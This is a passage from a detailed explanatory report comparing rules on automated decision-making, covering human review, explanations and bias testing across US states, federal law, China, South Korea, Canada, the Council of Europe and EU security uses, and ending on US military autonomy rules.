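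The California rules also cover fewer systems than Colorado's. The software must "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who clicked "confirm" on 460 rejections would not meet this standard, so the rules would still apply. They would not apply if she properly read each CV, even if the score swayed her. Colorado's law could cover the software in both cases.

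| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Software's role | Materially influences the decision | Replaces human decision-making |
| Notice before use | That the company uses ADMT, and how to learn more | How it works, the person's rights and the alternative process |
| Information afterwards | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, with more on request | On request |
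| Correction of data | Yes | Only under the general privacy law |
| Access to a human | Review after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |

California requires a business to explain, if a person asks, how the software processed their information to produce its output, what that output was and how the business used it. This is more detailed than the basic description in Colorado's statute and closer to the European right to an explanation.

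People in California can also opt out, and the business must then decide about them by another process. But a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal, because it is cheaper to review only the decisions people contest than to keep a second process ready for anyone who wants it. An opt-out is more useful to people who already know that software tends to misread their unusual CV, while an appeal better suits someone like the supervisor, who had no reason to expect a problem.

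The supervisor might get neither, though, because a business can refuse both if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The warehouse company would presumably claim this exception, but it could not be confident that it qualified unless it had compared its results across groups. The rule therefore gives it a reason to test for bias, though it does not require an audit. Software can misread one applicant's dates and still work well overall, so the exception might still apply. The supervisor could then find out what had gone wrong but have no right to make anyone reconsider, whereas Colorado would probably give her a review.

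### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal or tell them how to obtain those reasons. Lenders must normally notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The duty to explain applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, regardless of how much the software influenced it.

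Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, such as too little income or too many missed payments. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, told lenders that an algorithm's complexity does not excuse them from giving these reasons. A lender also cannot choose the closest reason on a standard form if it was not the real one.

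The German woman who went to court over her SCHUFA score would have had a simpler route in the US, where the bank itself would have had to tell her why it refused her. American applicants can also sue a lender that breaks this rule, unlike people who receive no explanation under Colorado's act. But the federal act does not entitle them to have a person reconsider the refusal, and the lender must list only its principal reasons, not how much each factor counted or what change would have produced a different result.

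Lenders in Colorado can send a single notice that meets both federal and state requirements. To meet the state's requirements, they can add to the federal notice a short statement that automated decision-making technology (ADMT) materially influenced the decision, along with instructions for using the rights under state law.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's November 2025 proposal to change Regulation B did not remove the duty to give reasons for a refusal. The proposed changes concerned discrimination, and the main one would have ended lenders' liability under the federal act for neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group.

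### Federal agencies' own AI

Federal agencies must follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Software that decides who receives a public benefit would be a typical example.

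An agency must test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. It must also arrange suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people affected by the system's decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

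An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An understaffed benefits office might argue that human review would stop its work, even though mistakes there could do a lot of harm. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them, but they do not need outside approval.

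The memorandum excludes national security systems and lets agencies run limited pilot projects without the minimum practices. The words "principal basis" also exclude some influential software. An official who treated a fraud score as one of five equal considerations in stopping someone's benefits could argue that it was not a principal basis for the decision. Under Colorado's test, the score would probably count as a material influence.

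Like any executive memorandum, M-25-21 is also easy to replace. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, issued a year earlier, that had more specific requirements to reduce algorithmic discrimination and notify people of adverse decisions. Someone whose benefits stopped because an agency ignored M-25-21 ordinarily could not sue to enforce it and would have to rely on other law.

### The federal effort to override state laws

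In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. It set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 ban on algorithmic discrimination, saying it might force AI models to produce false results.

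The order does not cancel any state law. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a statute, and courts can strike down those that violate the Constitution. Federal agencies can sometimes pre-empt state laws too, but only with powers Congress has given them.

Congress has been reluctant to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that pre-emption bills had not succeeded by the time the Justice Department joined the case. The administration published a framework for national legislation in March 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that two House members, one from each party, then released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting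 the development of AI models" for three years.

That wording would probably not affect the duties of a company that uses hiring software, because the notice and human review requirements in SB 26-189 apply to using a system, not developing it. It would be more likely to affect the documentation that Colorado requires from developers.

The administration has kept criticising Colorado even after the state changed its law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the 2024 act, which Colorado had repealed two months earlier. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new rules in both Colorado and California to start on 1 January.

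Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies should not have to follow a different law in every state. A company that used the same hiring software in New York City, Denver and Los Angeles would need an audit in New York and a different notice in each city. xAI complained that Colorado's original act imposed "onerous, nationwide requirements", since a developer cannot easily build a separate model for one state. Some Democrats share this concern. Jenner & Block quote Polis and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, as warning that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector.

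Defenders of state laws reply that people need protection now and that Congress has not provided it. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's act, argued in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose a job or a home because of automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision". States can also correct their mistakes, as Colorado did when it replaced an act that its governor had doubted.

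The patchwork argument is a good reason for having one national standard, but not for removing state rules without replacing them. The June draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, which would not help a job applicant whose CV was misread. If Congress replaced the state laws on automated decisions with only those requirements, a rejected borrower would still receive reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the night-shift supervisor would lose her right to an explanation.

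## What do China, South Korea, Canada and the Council of Europe require?

China lets people demand an explanation of an important automated decision, and refuse the decision if software made it alone. South Korea requires human oversight and explanations for AI in fields such as hiring and health care, but is not yet fining companies that break the rules. Canada has detailed rules on human involvement, explanations and bias testing, but they apply only to the federal government. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is much vaguer and has not come into force. None of the four requires an independent bias audit like New York City's.

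### China's right to refuse

Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in force since November 2021, covers automated decisions. Anyone who uses personal information to make such decisions must ensure "the fairness and justice of the results", as translated in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*. Companies may not use automated decisions to charge some customers unreasonably different prices, and they must give people a way to avoid personalised marketing. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can ask for an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

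Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025) describes the last of these in the GDPR's words, as a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. But the EU's court treats the GDPR rule as a prohibition, whereas the Chinese right applies only if someone uses it. A Chinese warehouse company could let its software send all 460 rejections without breaching this part of Article 24 if no applicant objected. However, unlike the GDPR rule, the Chinese right has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

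If the night-shift supervisor used her right to refuse the automated rejection, a recruiter would presumably have to decide again, but Article 24 does not say so and sets no standard for the new decision. Her right to an explanation may be more useful, because only the right to refuse is limited to decisions made "solely" by automated means. Applicants whom a recruiter passed over because of a low automated ranking might therefore also be able to ask for an explanation. This reading relies on a translation, and PCPD, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, notes that the official English version is for reference only.

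The law requires companies to produce fair results but does not require them to test for bias. Companies must assess the impact on people before making automated decisions, and Baker McKenzie notes that they must keep the records for at least three years. Since May 2025, companies that handle data on more than ten million people must also audit their compliance with the whole law at least every two years. Neither rule requires a company to publish how its results differ between men and women. The maximum fine is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, according to PCPD, and people can sue a company that rejects their request.

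Separate agency rules, in force since March 2022, cover apps and websites that use algorithms to recommend content, rank results or assign work. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations, explain algorithms that have a major effect on users' rights, and regularly review their models, data and results. They must also arrange for human intervention, but mainly so that home pages and trending lists promote information in line with "mainstream values", which serves the state's purposes more than the user's. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for better AI ethics rules and safety supervision but gives individuals no new right to a human decision.

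The data protection law applies to the police and security services, with exceptions. Its section on state bodies lets them withhold notice when the law requires secrecy or when notice would obstruct their official duties, and people who therefore never learn of an automated decision cannot ask for an explanation of it.

### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists health care, energy, transport, hiring and biometric analysis among the fields covered. The Act also covers the assessment of school pupils and lets the government add more areas by decree, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

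In South Korea, an operator must determine whether its system is high-impact before deploying it, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. If the system is high-impact, the operator must arrange human oversight and adopt a plan to protect users. It must also be able to give a meaningful explanation of the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it, as far as technically feasible. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that would also require operators to publish core information about how they govern their AI, while protecting trade secrets.

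These duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A warehouse company that bought CV software only for its own hiring could argue that it is only a user and has no duties under the Act. The software maker would have to provide for oversight, but it would not know that the supervisor had been rejected or why the cut-off was so high. In the EU, the warehouse company itself would have to appoint an overseer.

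The supervisor would do better under South Korea's data protection law. Since March 2024, the law has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or ask for an explanation of it, with some exceptions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require a bias audit. Operators of high-impact AI need only try to assess its effect on fundamental rights in advance. Government bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment, so vendors that want to sell to them have a commercial reason to do one.

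Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, explains that the minister can investigate a suspected breach of the high-impact duties, including after a complaint, and can then order the company to stop or correct the breach. A company that fails to provide human oversight can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but only if it ignores such an order. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027.

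Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported a dispute over the draft decree between critics who called AI "effectively unregulated" and others who worried about the country's competitiveness. APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights organisations, object to the narrow definition of high-impact AI, the low penalties and the weak remedies for people harmed by AI. The objection to the penalties is convincing, since the maximum fine is less than a full-time overseer would typically earn in a year. A grace period is easier to defend because the law is new and its detailed rules arrived late, but it doesn't help anyone harmed while it lasts.

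APC and Jinbonet also criticise the Act's exemption for AI used solely for defence and national security. A presidential decree settles the details. Because of the word "solely", the Act should still cover a face-recognition system that detectives also used for ordinary crimes.

### Canada's impact score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an internal directive that binds federal departments, but the government can change it without a vote in Parliament. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an official approve each result.

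Before launching a system, the department must answer a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questions carry different weights and concern the system's design, its data, the type of decision and the likely impact. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts the answers into a percentage, which puts the system at one of four levels. The main requirements are:

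| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Up to 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Explanation | General, for common results | On request after a refusal | With every refusal | With every refusal |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
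| Bias testing | Data and model | Also analyse effects by gender and other identity factors | As level 2 | As level 2 |

Suppose the night-shift supervisor is still out of work and applies to a Canadian federal department for unemployment benefit. The department's software misreads her six years of work as six months and finds her ineligible. When the department assessed the software before launch, the software scored 90 out of 200 points, or 45 per cent, which is level 2.

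At level 2, the software can refuse her without anyone looking at her file. If she asks why, the department must explain the software's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main reasons for the refusal. This explanation should reveal the mistake. The department must also tell her how to challenge the decision.

The score depends partly on how long the effects of a decision last and how easily the department can reverse it. If the department had accepted that a wrongly refused applicant might lose her home before anyone corrected the mistake, its answers might have added 24 points, raising the score to 57 per cent, or level 3. At that level, a person would have to make the final decision, and the supervisor would get the explanation without asking. The official might still trust the software and miss the error.

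A few answers can determine whether a human takes part at all, and the department answering the questions would have to pay for that human. The government does limit the room for manipulation. Carrying out the required safeguards does not lower a system's level, so a department cannot avoid human decisions by promising better training. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, review starts at level 2, so an outside expert may see the department's reasoning in a borderline case like this one. At level 1, the public has only the published assessment.

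The department must test the data and model for unintended bias at every level and monitor the results after launch. This goes further than the EU AI Act's duty to examine data before sale. But the department can do the testing itself, and the directive does not prescribe an impact ratio or any other metric.

The text published by the Government of Canada (2021) excludes "any National Security Systems". The exclusion applies to individual systems rather than whole departments, so it does not exempt the immigration department from assessing ordinary software that sorts visa applications.

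Private companies have no equivalent federal duties. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated them, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Since September 2023, Quebec has required companies to tell people about fully automated decisions, explain the reasons on request and let them put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

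### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Of the 21 signatories to its Framework Convention on AI, only the EU had ratified it by October 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The convention comes into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait following the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would not come into force until 1 April 2027. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), Switzerland is preparing to ratify.

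Once in force, the treaty would require governments to apply its principles to public authorities but would give them more choice about private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Norway will apply the same principles to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Those measures can be voluntary, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). A Norwegian warehouse company could therefore face binding duties while a Ukrainian one received only guidance.

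The treaty's explanation duty is the clearest of the three. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, people must get enough information to contest decisions it made or "substantially informed". That wording would cover a recruiter's choice from a ranked list as well as an automatic rejection, if the country accepted that hiring software could significantly affect human rights. On bias, governments must have measures to ensure that AI respects equality and the ban on discrimination. They must also require testing before first use "where appropriate". The explanatory report mentions giving independent auditors access as one possible form of testing, but the treaty does not require it.

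Article 8 of the treaty calls for "oversight", which can mean supervision by regulators or auditors and does not have to involve a person who can overrule the system. *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) traces how negotiators removed a stronger duty. The first draft, in June 2022, gave people a right to human review of decisions that AI took or substantially informed. Negotiators had removed that right by July 2023, and by December they had also dropped a duty to offer contact with a human where appropriate. The talks took place behind closed doors, but the United States reportedly opposed binding language on human involvement. The Council's parliamentary assembly unanimously asked for human review to be restored, but the final text does not mention it.

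The explanatory report still mentions human oversight, as an example of the safeguards that governments "should" provide. The report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and Amoroso accepts that it creates no obligation. He argues instead that human rights law already requires governments to protect people from foreseeable harm, and that this duty includes human oversight because people can catch errors that machines cannot recognise. If he is right, governments have this duty whether or not the treaty comes into force. But his argument depends on reviewers catching those errors, and a government could reply that testing or an effective appeal protects people just as well.

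Governments do not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not apply to defence, which is outside the Council of Europe's remit. Ordinary policing is covered unless national security is at stake.

| | Legal force in December 2026 | Human oversight | Explanation | Bias testing |
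|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Statute and agency rules, in force | Right to refuse solely automated decisions | On request, for decisions with a major effect | Results must be fair; companies assess impact themselves |
| South Korea | Statute in force, but no fines yet | Required for high-impact AI | Results, main criteria and training data, where feasible | No required test; operators should try to assess impact on rights |
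| Canada | Internal directive for federal departments | A person decides at levels 3 and 4 | Depends on impact level | Required at every level |
| Council of Europe | Treaty not in force | Not in the treaty; recommended in the explanatory report | Enough information to contest a decision | Where appropriate |

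## Do the civilian rules reach police, border and national security uses?

The EU's rules on AI apply to police forces and border agencies, with many exceptions. They mostly do not apply to national security work, and the AI Act does not apply to defence at all. Whether the rules apply depends on what a system is used for, regardless of the kind of organisation using it. A police force that wants to use live facial recognition to find a wanted man in a crowd normally needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, but an intelligence service doing the same with the same software need only follow its own country's law.

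### What "exclusively" means

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity is involved. A system that a private contractor uses to analyse satellite images for an army is exempt, but one that a defence ministry uses to score applicants for civilian office jobs probably is not.

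A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers AI systems that move from one kind of use to another. If an army lends the image software from its drones to a mountain rescue team, the Act applies to the rescue work, and the team must make sure the software complies. If an army buys a commercial product, its military use of that product is exempt, whether or not it modifies the software. A company that markets one product for both military and civilian purposes has a provider's duties, but its military and intelligence customers have none.

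A vendor therefore cannot exempt a police product from the Act by also selling it to an army. It can avoid a provider's duties only for a version sold purely for defence or national security. South Korea's exemption, which uses the word "solely", appears to work similarly.

### Who decides what counts as national security

Each member state's government first decides what counts as national security, because the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state and the AI Act does not define the term. But the CJEU has repeatedly refused to treat a government's use of the label as conclusive.

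In *Privacy International* (2020), the CJEU considered a British law that let security agencies obtain phone and internet records in bulk from telecoms companies. It rejected the British government's argument that EU law did not apply, holding that a national security aim does not by itself exclude it. EU privacy rules applied because the British law imposed duties on companies that those rules covered. If a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on a company, those rules do not apply, although national law and the European Convention on Human Rights still do.

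On the same day, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society. Terrorism can threaten these, but ordinary crime does not, even when it is serious. The case also concerned a French law that made telecoms companies scan their traffic data automatically for signs of terrorism. The court allowed such scanning only during a serious threat that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. It also required a person to re-examine every positive result before anyone acted against an individual. EU law can therefore require human review even in counter-terrorism.

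The court took a similarly narrow view in a 2024 case about an Austrian parliamentary committee that had published a witness's name while investigating the country's state security police. The court held that the GDPR applied because an inquiry into a security agency does not itself safeguard national security.

The AI Act's exemption is harder to reconcile with these rulings because it also covers private companies. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* suggests that a future ruling may bring the Act's scope into line with the case law. It also predicts that other laws, and the difficulty of separating national security from public security, will limit the exemption's effect. Governments can reasonably reply to the first point that the court in *Privacy International* was interpreting a privacy law that already applied to telecoms companies, whereas the legislature deliberately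 gave the AI Act a narrower scope.

A police force that calls its work national security cannot rely on that reply. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, and its rules on live facial recognition list preventing terrorist attacks among the permitted police uses. Not all counter-terrorism policing can therefore be exempt. The Act could apply to only some cases handled by an agency such as France's DGSI, which both gathers intelligence and investigates crimes.

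The European Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices also favour a narrow reading, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* notes that the guidelines expressly place Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, within the Act's scope. The guidelines do not bind the courts.

### Live facial recognition

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to:

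- search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The list of crimes includes armed robbery but not shoplifting. The legislature adopted the ban partly because the technology could make many people feel constantly watched and discourage them from protesting.

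Even for these purposes, police need a national law that permits the practice, so the ban is complete in a country without one. They must assess the impact on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they cannot base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a match.

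How strict the ban is depends partly on the meaning of "real-time". The definition includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by recording a crowd and searching the footage a minute later. It does not say how long the delay must be before a search counts as retrospective. For retrospective searches aimed at a suspect or convicted offender, Article 26 requires police to request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. It makes an exception for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. It also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

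Public authorities have a later deadline for their older systems, so a police force whose software does not change significantly could search recorded footage for almost four more years without the approval the AI Act will eventually require. Data protection law and national criminal procedure may still restrict these searches.

Article 5 also bars police from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. They can still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime. Article 5 bars everyone, including police, from building a face database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV.

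Because of treaty opt-outs, the police rules on remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual risk assessment do not bind Denmark and bind Ireland only in part. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these rules rest on the EU's data protection powers, while the other bans rest on its powers over the internal market.

### Other police and border systems

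Annex III of the Act classes many other security uses as high-risk. For police, these include lie detectors and AI that judges the reliability of evidence, profiles people during an investigation, or estimates someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim. For border and immigration agencies, they include AI that assesses whether a traveller poses a risk, helps to examine asylum or visa applications, or identifies people. Searching for a traveller's face in a list of thousands is high-risk, but an airport gate that only compares the face with their passport photo is not.

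From December 2027, these agencies will have the same basic duties as other deployers, including assigning competent overseers. Like most public bodies, they will also have to assess their systems' impact on fundamental rights. The EU's own large migration and police databases have until the end of 2030 to comply if their AI components enter service before August 2027.

The public will learn less about these systems than about hiring software. Police, migration and border authorities, and the providers of their systems, register in a part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Those entries omit the description of a system's data and logic and the summary of the fundamental rights assessment. Police also have a weaker duty to tell people about the software, because the Law Enforcement Directive lets national law delay, restrict or remove the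 notice where giving it would obstruct an investigation.

The Act also exempts foreign authorities that use AI under a police or judicial cooperation agreement with adequate safeguards. An EU police force that receives a match from such a partner must still use it lawfully, but the Act does not require the partner to supervise its software.

### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

When police process personal data to investigate crime, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Member states had to write the directive into national law by May 2018. Its Article 11, the counterpart of the GDPR's Article 22, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision. That law must give the person at least the right to human intervention.

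Police therefore cannot rely on a contract or consent, as a company can. But Article 11 does not limit the kinds of decision that a law may automate, so parliaments have considerable freedom. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion, but it does not require anyone to test for such discrimination.

The directive's duty to explain decisions is weak. A recital mentions an explanation of the decision, but the binding right of access does not cover the software's logic, as the GDPR's does. The 2025 ruling that helped the Austrian phone customer is therefore hard to apply to someone whom police software has flagged. Police can also restrict access to the data itself. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf, but the authority may be able to tell her only that it has done so.

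### Self-learning systems and air passengers

*Ligue des droits humains* is the CJEU's most detailed ruling on human review of automated security checks. It concerned passenger name records, the booking data that airlines collect, such as names, itineraries and payment details. *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations* (2023) points out that airlines did not originally collect this information, which can include meal preferences and requests for health assistance, to fight terrorism. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines must send these records to a national unit, whose software compares passengers with police databases and with criteria intended to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review any match before the unit passes it on.

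The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017. As *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* explains, Belgian law let the group sue without finding an affected passenger first. This matters in security cases because people often do not know that software has flagged them. In the group's case, Belgium's Constitutional Court sent the CJEU ten questions.

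On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), reports that countries cannot process this data for flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The full judgment also lets them cover selected routes or airports for other reasons, such as signs of serious crime there.

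The court also concluded that the directive's call for "pre-determined" criteria rules out machine learning "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. The judges reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot check the match properly and the passenger cannot challenge it effectively in court.

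It is less clear whether the unit could train a model once, have experts approve it and then leave it unchanged. Such a model would not modify its own criteria, so it might fall outside the wording of the ban. But if the experts could not explain its individual results, most of the court's reasons for the ban would still apply. The court interpreted only the passenger data directive, but it based its concern for an effective court challenge on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so lawyers could raise the same objection to other opaque police software.

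The judges had good reason to insist on human review, because figures before the court showed that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers rejected the automated match for at least five of every six people flagged. The court required countries to set clear, objective criteria for the reviewers and keep records of their work. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities should prefer the reviewer's.

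The ruling also addressed bias, and *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) calls it a landmark on discrimination and algorithmic profiling. The criteria must not discriminate directly or indirectly, and must take account of facts both for and against a passenger. The court did not require a bias audit or set an impact ratio.

EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) called it regrettable that the directive survived. Human review can stop an innocent passenger from being questioned, but it does not address EDRi's more basic objection to collecting everyone's data.

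### One face-matching tool, four users

Suppose a company sells the same face-matching tool to a city police force, a border agency, an intelligence service and an army. Each connects it to live cameras and a list of wanted people. If 50,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the tool wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will produce about 50 false matches. One of these matches the night-shift supervisor from the warehouse example to an armed robber.

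The police force needs a national law and outside approval before it can run the search at a railway station. An officer could not lawfully arrest the supervisor based on the match alone. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two-person check on matches will normally protect her, unless a law waives it. She could also request an explanation under Article 86, unless the law restricts that right.

A border agency doesn't need a judge's approval under Article 5 of the EU AI Act to use facial recognition cameras at passport control, because a recital says border control areas are not public places. The Act's high-risk duties still apply. If the agency is looking for robbery suspects, the Law Enforcement Directive governs its use of a traveller's data. If it is deciding whether to let the traveller into the country, the GDPR generally applies.

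The intelligence service has no duties under the AI Act. If it uses an AI system to identify a person and gives her name to the police, the police still cannot make a solely automated decision about her. But it is unclear whether receiving the name counts as using the AI system. If it does not, the police could benefit from a search that they could not lawfully have run themselves.

The army has no duties under the Act either, whether it uses the tool to guard a base or to find an enemy commander. Human rights law and the law of armed conflict may still restrict what it does with a match.

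| | City police | Border agency | Intelligence service | Army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside approval for live search | Required now | Not under the AI Act | Only if national law requires it | Only if national law requires it |
| Competent overseers | From December 2027 | From December 2027 | No AI Act duty | No AI Act duty |
| Two people confirm a match | From December 2027, unless waived | From December 2027, unless waived | No AI Act duty | No AI Act duty |
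| Explanation | Article 86, with exceptions | Article 86, with exceptions; GDPR for entry decisions | No AI Act right | No AI Act right |
| Independent bias audit | No | No | No | No |

The dates apply to new systems. Because the company also sells to police, it will have to examine its data for bias and design the tool for human oversight. All four customers may therefore get the same override button, but EU law will require only the police and the border agency to assign someone competent to use it.

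### Should security agencies be exempt?

Governments' main legal argument is that member states never gave the EU power over national security. The AI Act's recital adds that international law is a better framework for AI used in lethal force, and that national security work has its own operational needs. The limit on EU powers explains why the EU has not regulated intelligence services, but it is not a reason to leave them unregulated. National parliaments could write the same oversight duties into their own laws, though the AI Act does not require it.

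Secrecy is a stronger practical reason. A public register that described a watch list or a tool's weaknesses could help suspects avoid detection. But when a police or immigration authority develops its own high-risk AI, the Act already keeps the technical documents on the authority's premises and lets inspectors with security clearance demand immediate access. Intelligence services could work under a similar rule, so secrecy justifies excluding the public but not all inspectors.

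Agencies also need to act quickly. A soldier under fire cannot wait for two people to confirm a match, but an analyst who spends weeks compiling a watch list has time for that check. The Act already allows police to get approval afterwards in an emergency.

Human rights groups worry that police will use the national security exemption to get around the bans, according to Tech Policy Press. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a force that considered an operation exempt would not have to report it under the Act.

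For police and border systems, the data protection authority, or an equally independent body, has access to the technical documents and the providers' training and testing data. It can also demand the source code if other checks are not enough. The European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for Europol and Frontex. Each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so in some countries a police force that breaks the rules may face no fine.

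Oversight of intelligence services varies by country. Belgium's Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee can investigate the civilian and military intelligence services and is also their data protection authority. Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces can inspect files and visit units unannounced, but is mainly concerned with soldiers' rights and parliament's control of the armed forces. Neither body enforces the AI Act, so they can object to a face-matching tool only if it breaks some other law.

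## What do US rules require of military and intelligence AI?

The US military may build and use autonomous weapons, including ones that pick and attack targets with nobody watching. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to allow for human judgment and pass realistic tests, and some also need approval from senior officials. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not cover separate software that only recommends targets. Congress has required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but has left the rules on human judgment to the directive. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The same order appears to have ended the main rules for AI in US intelligence work.

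### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the latest public version of the directive. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual targets or specific groups of targets, and autonomous if the weapon can select them itself.

If an operator picks out a column of six enemy tanks on a screen and fires a missile that steers itself towards them, the missile is semi-autonomous, because a particular formation counts as a specific group. A drone that the operator sends to search a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

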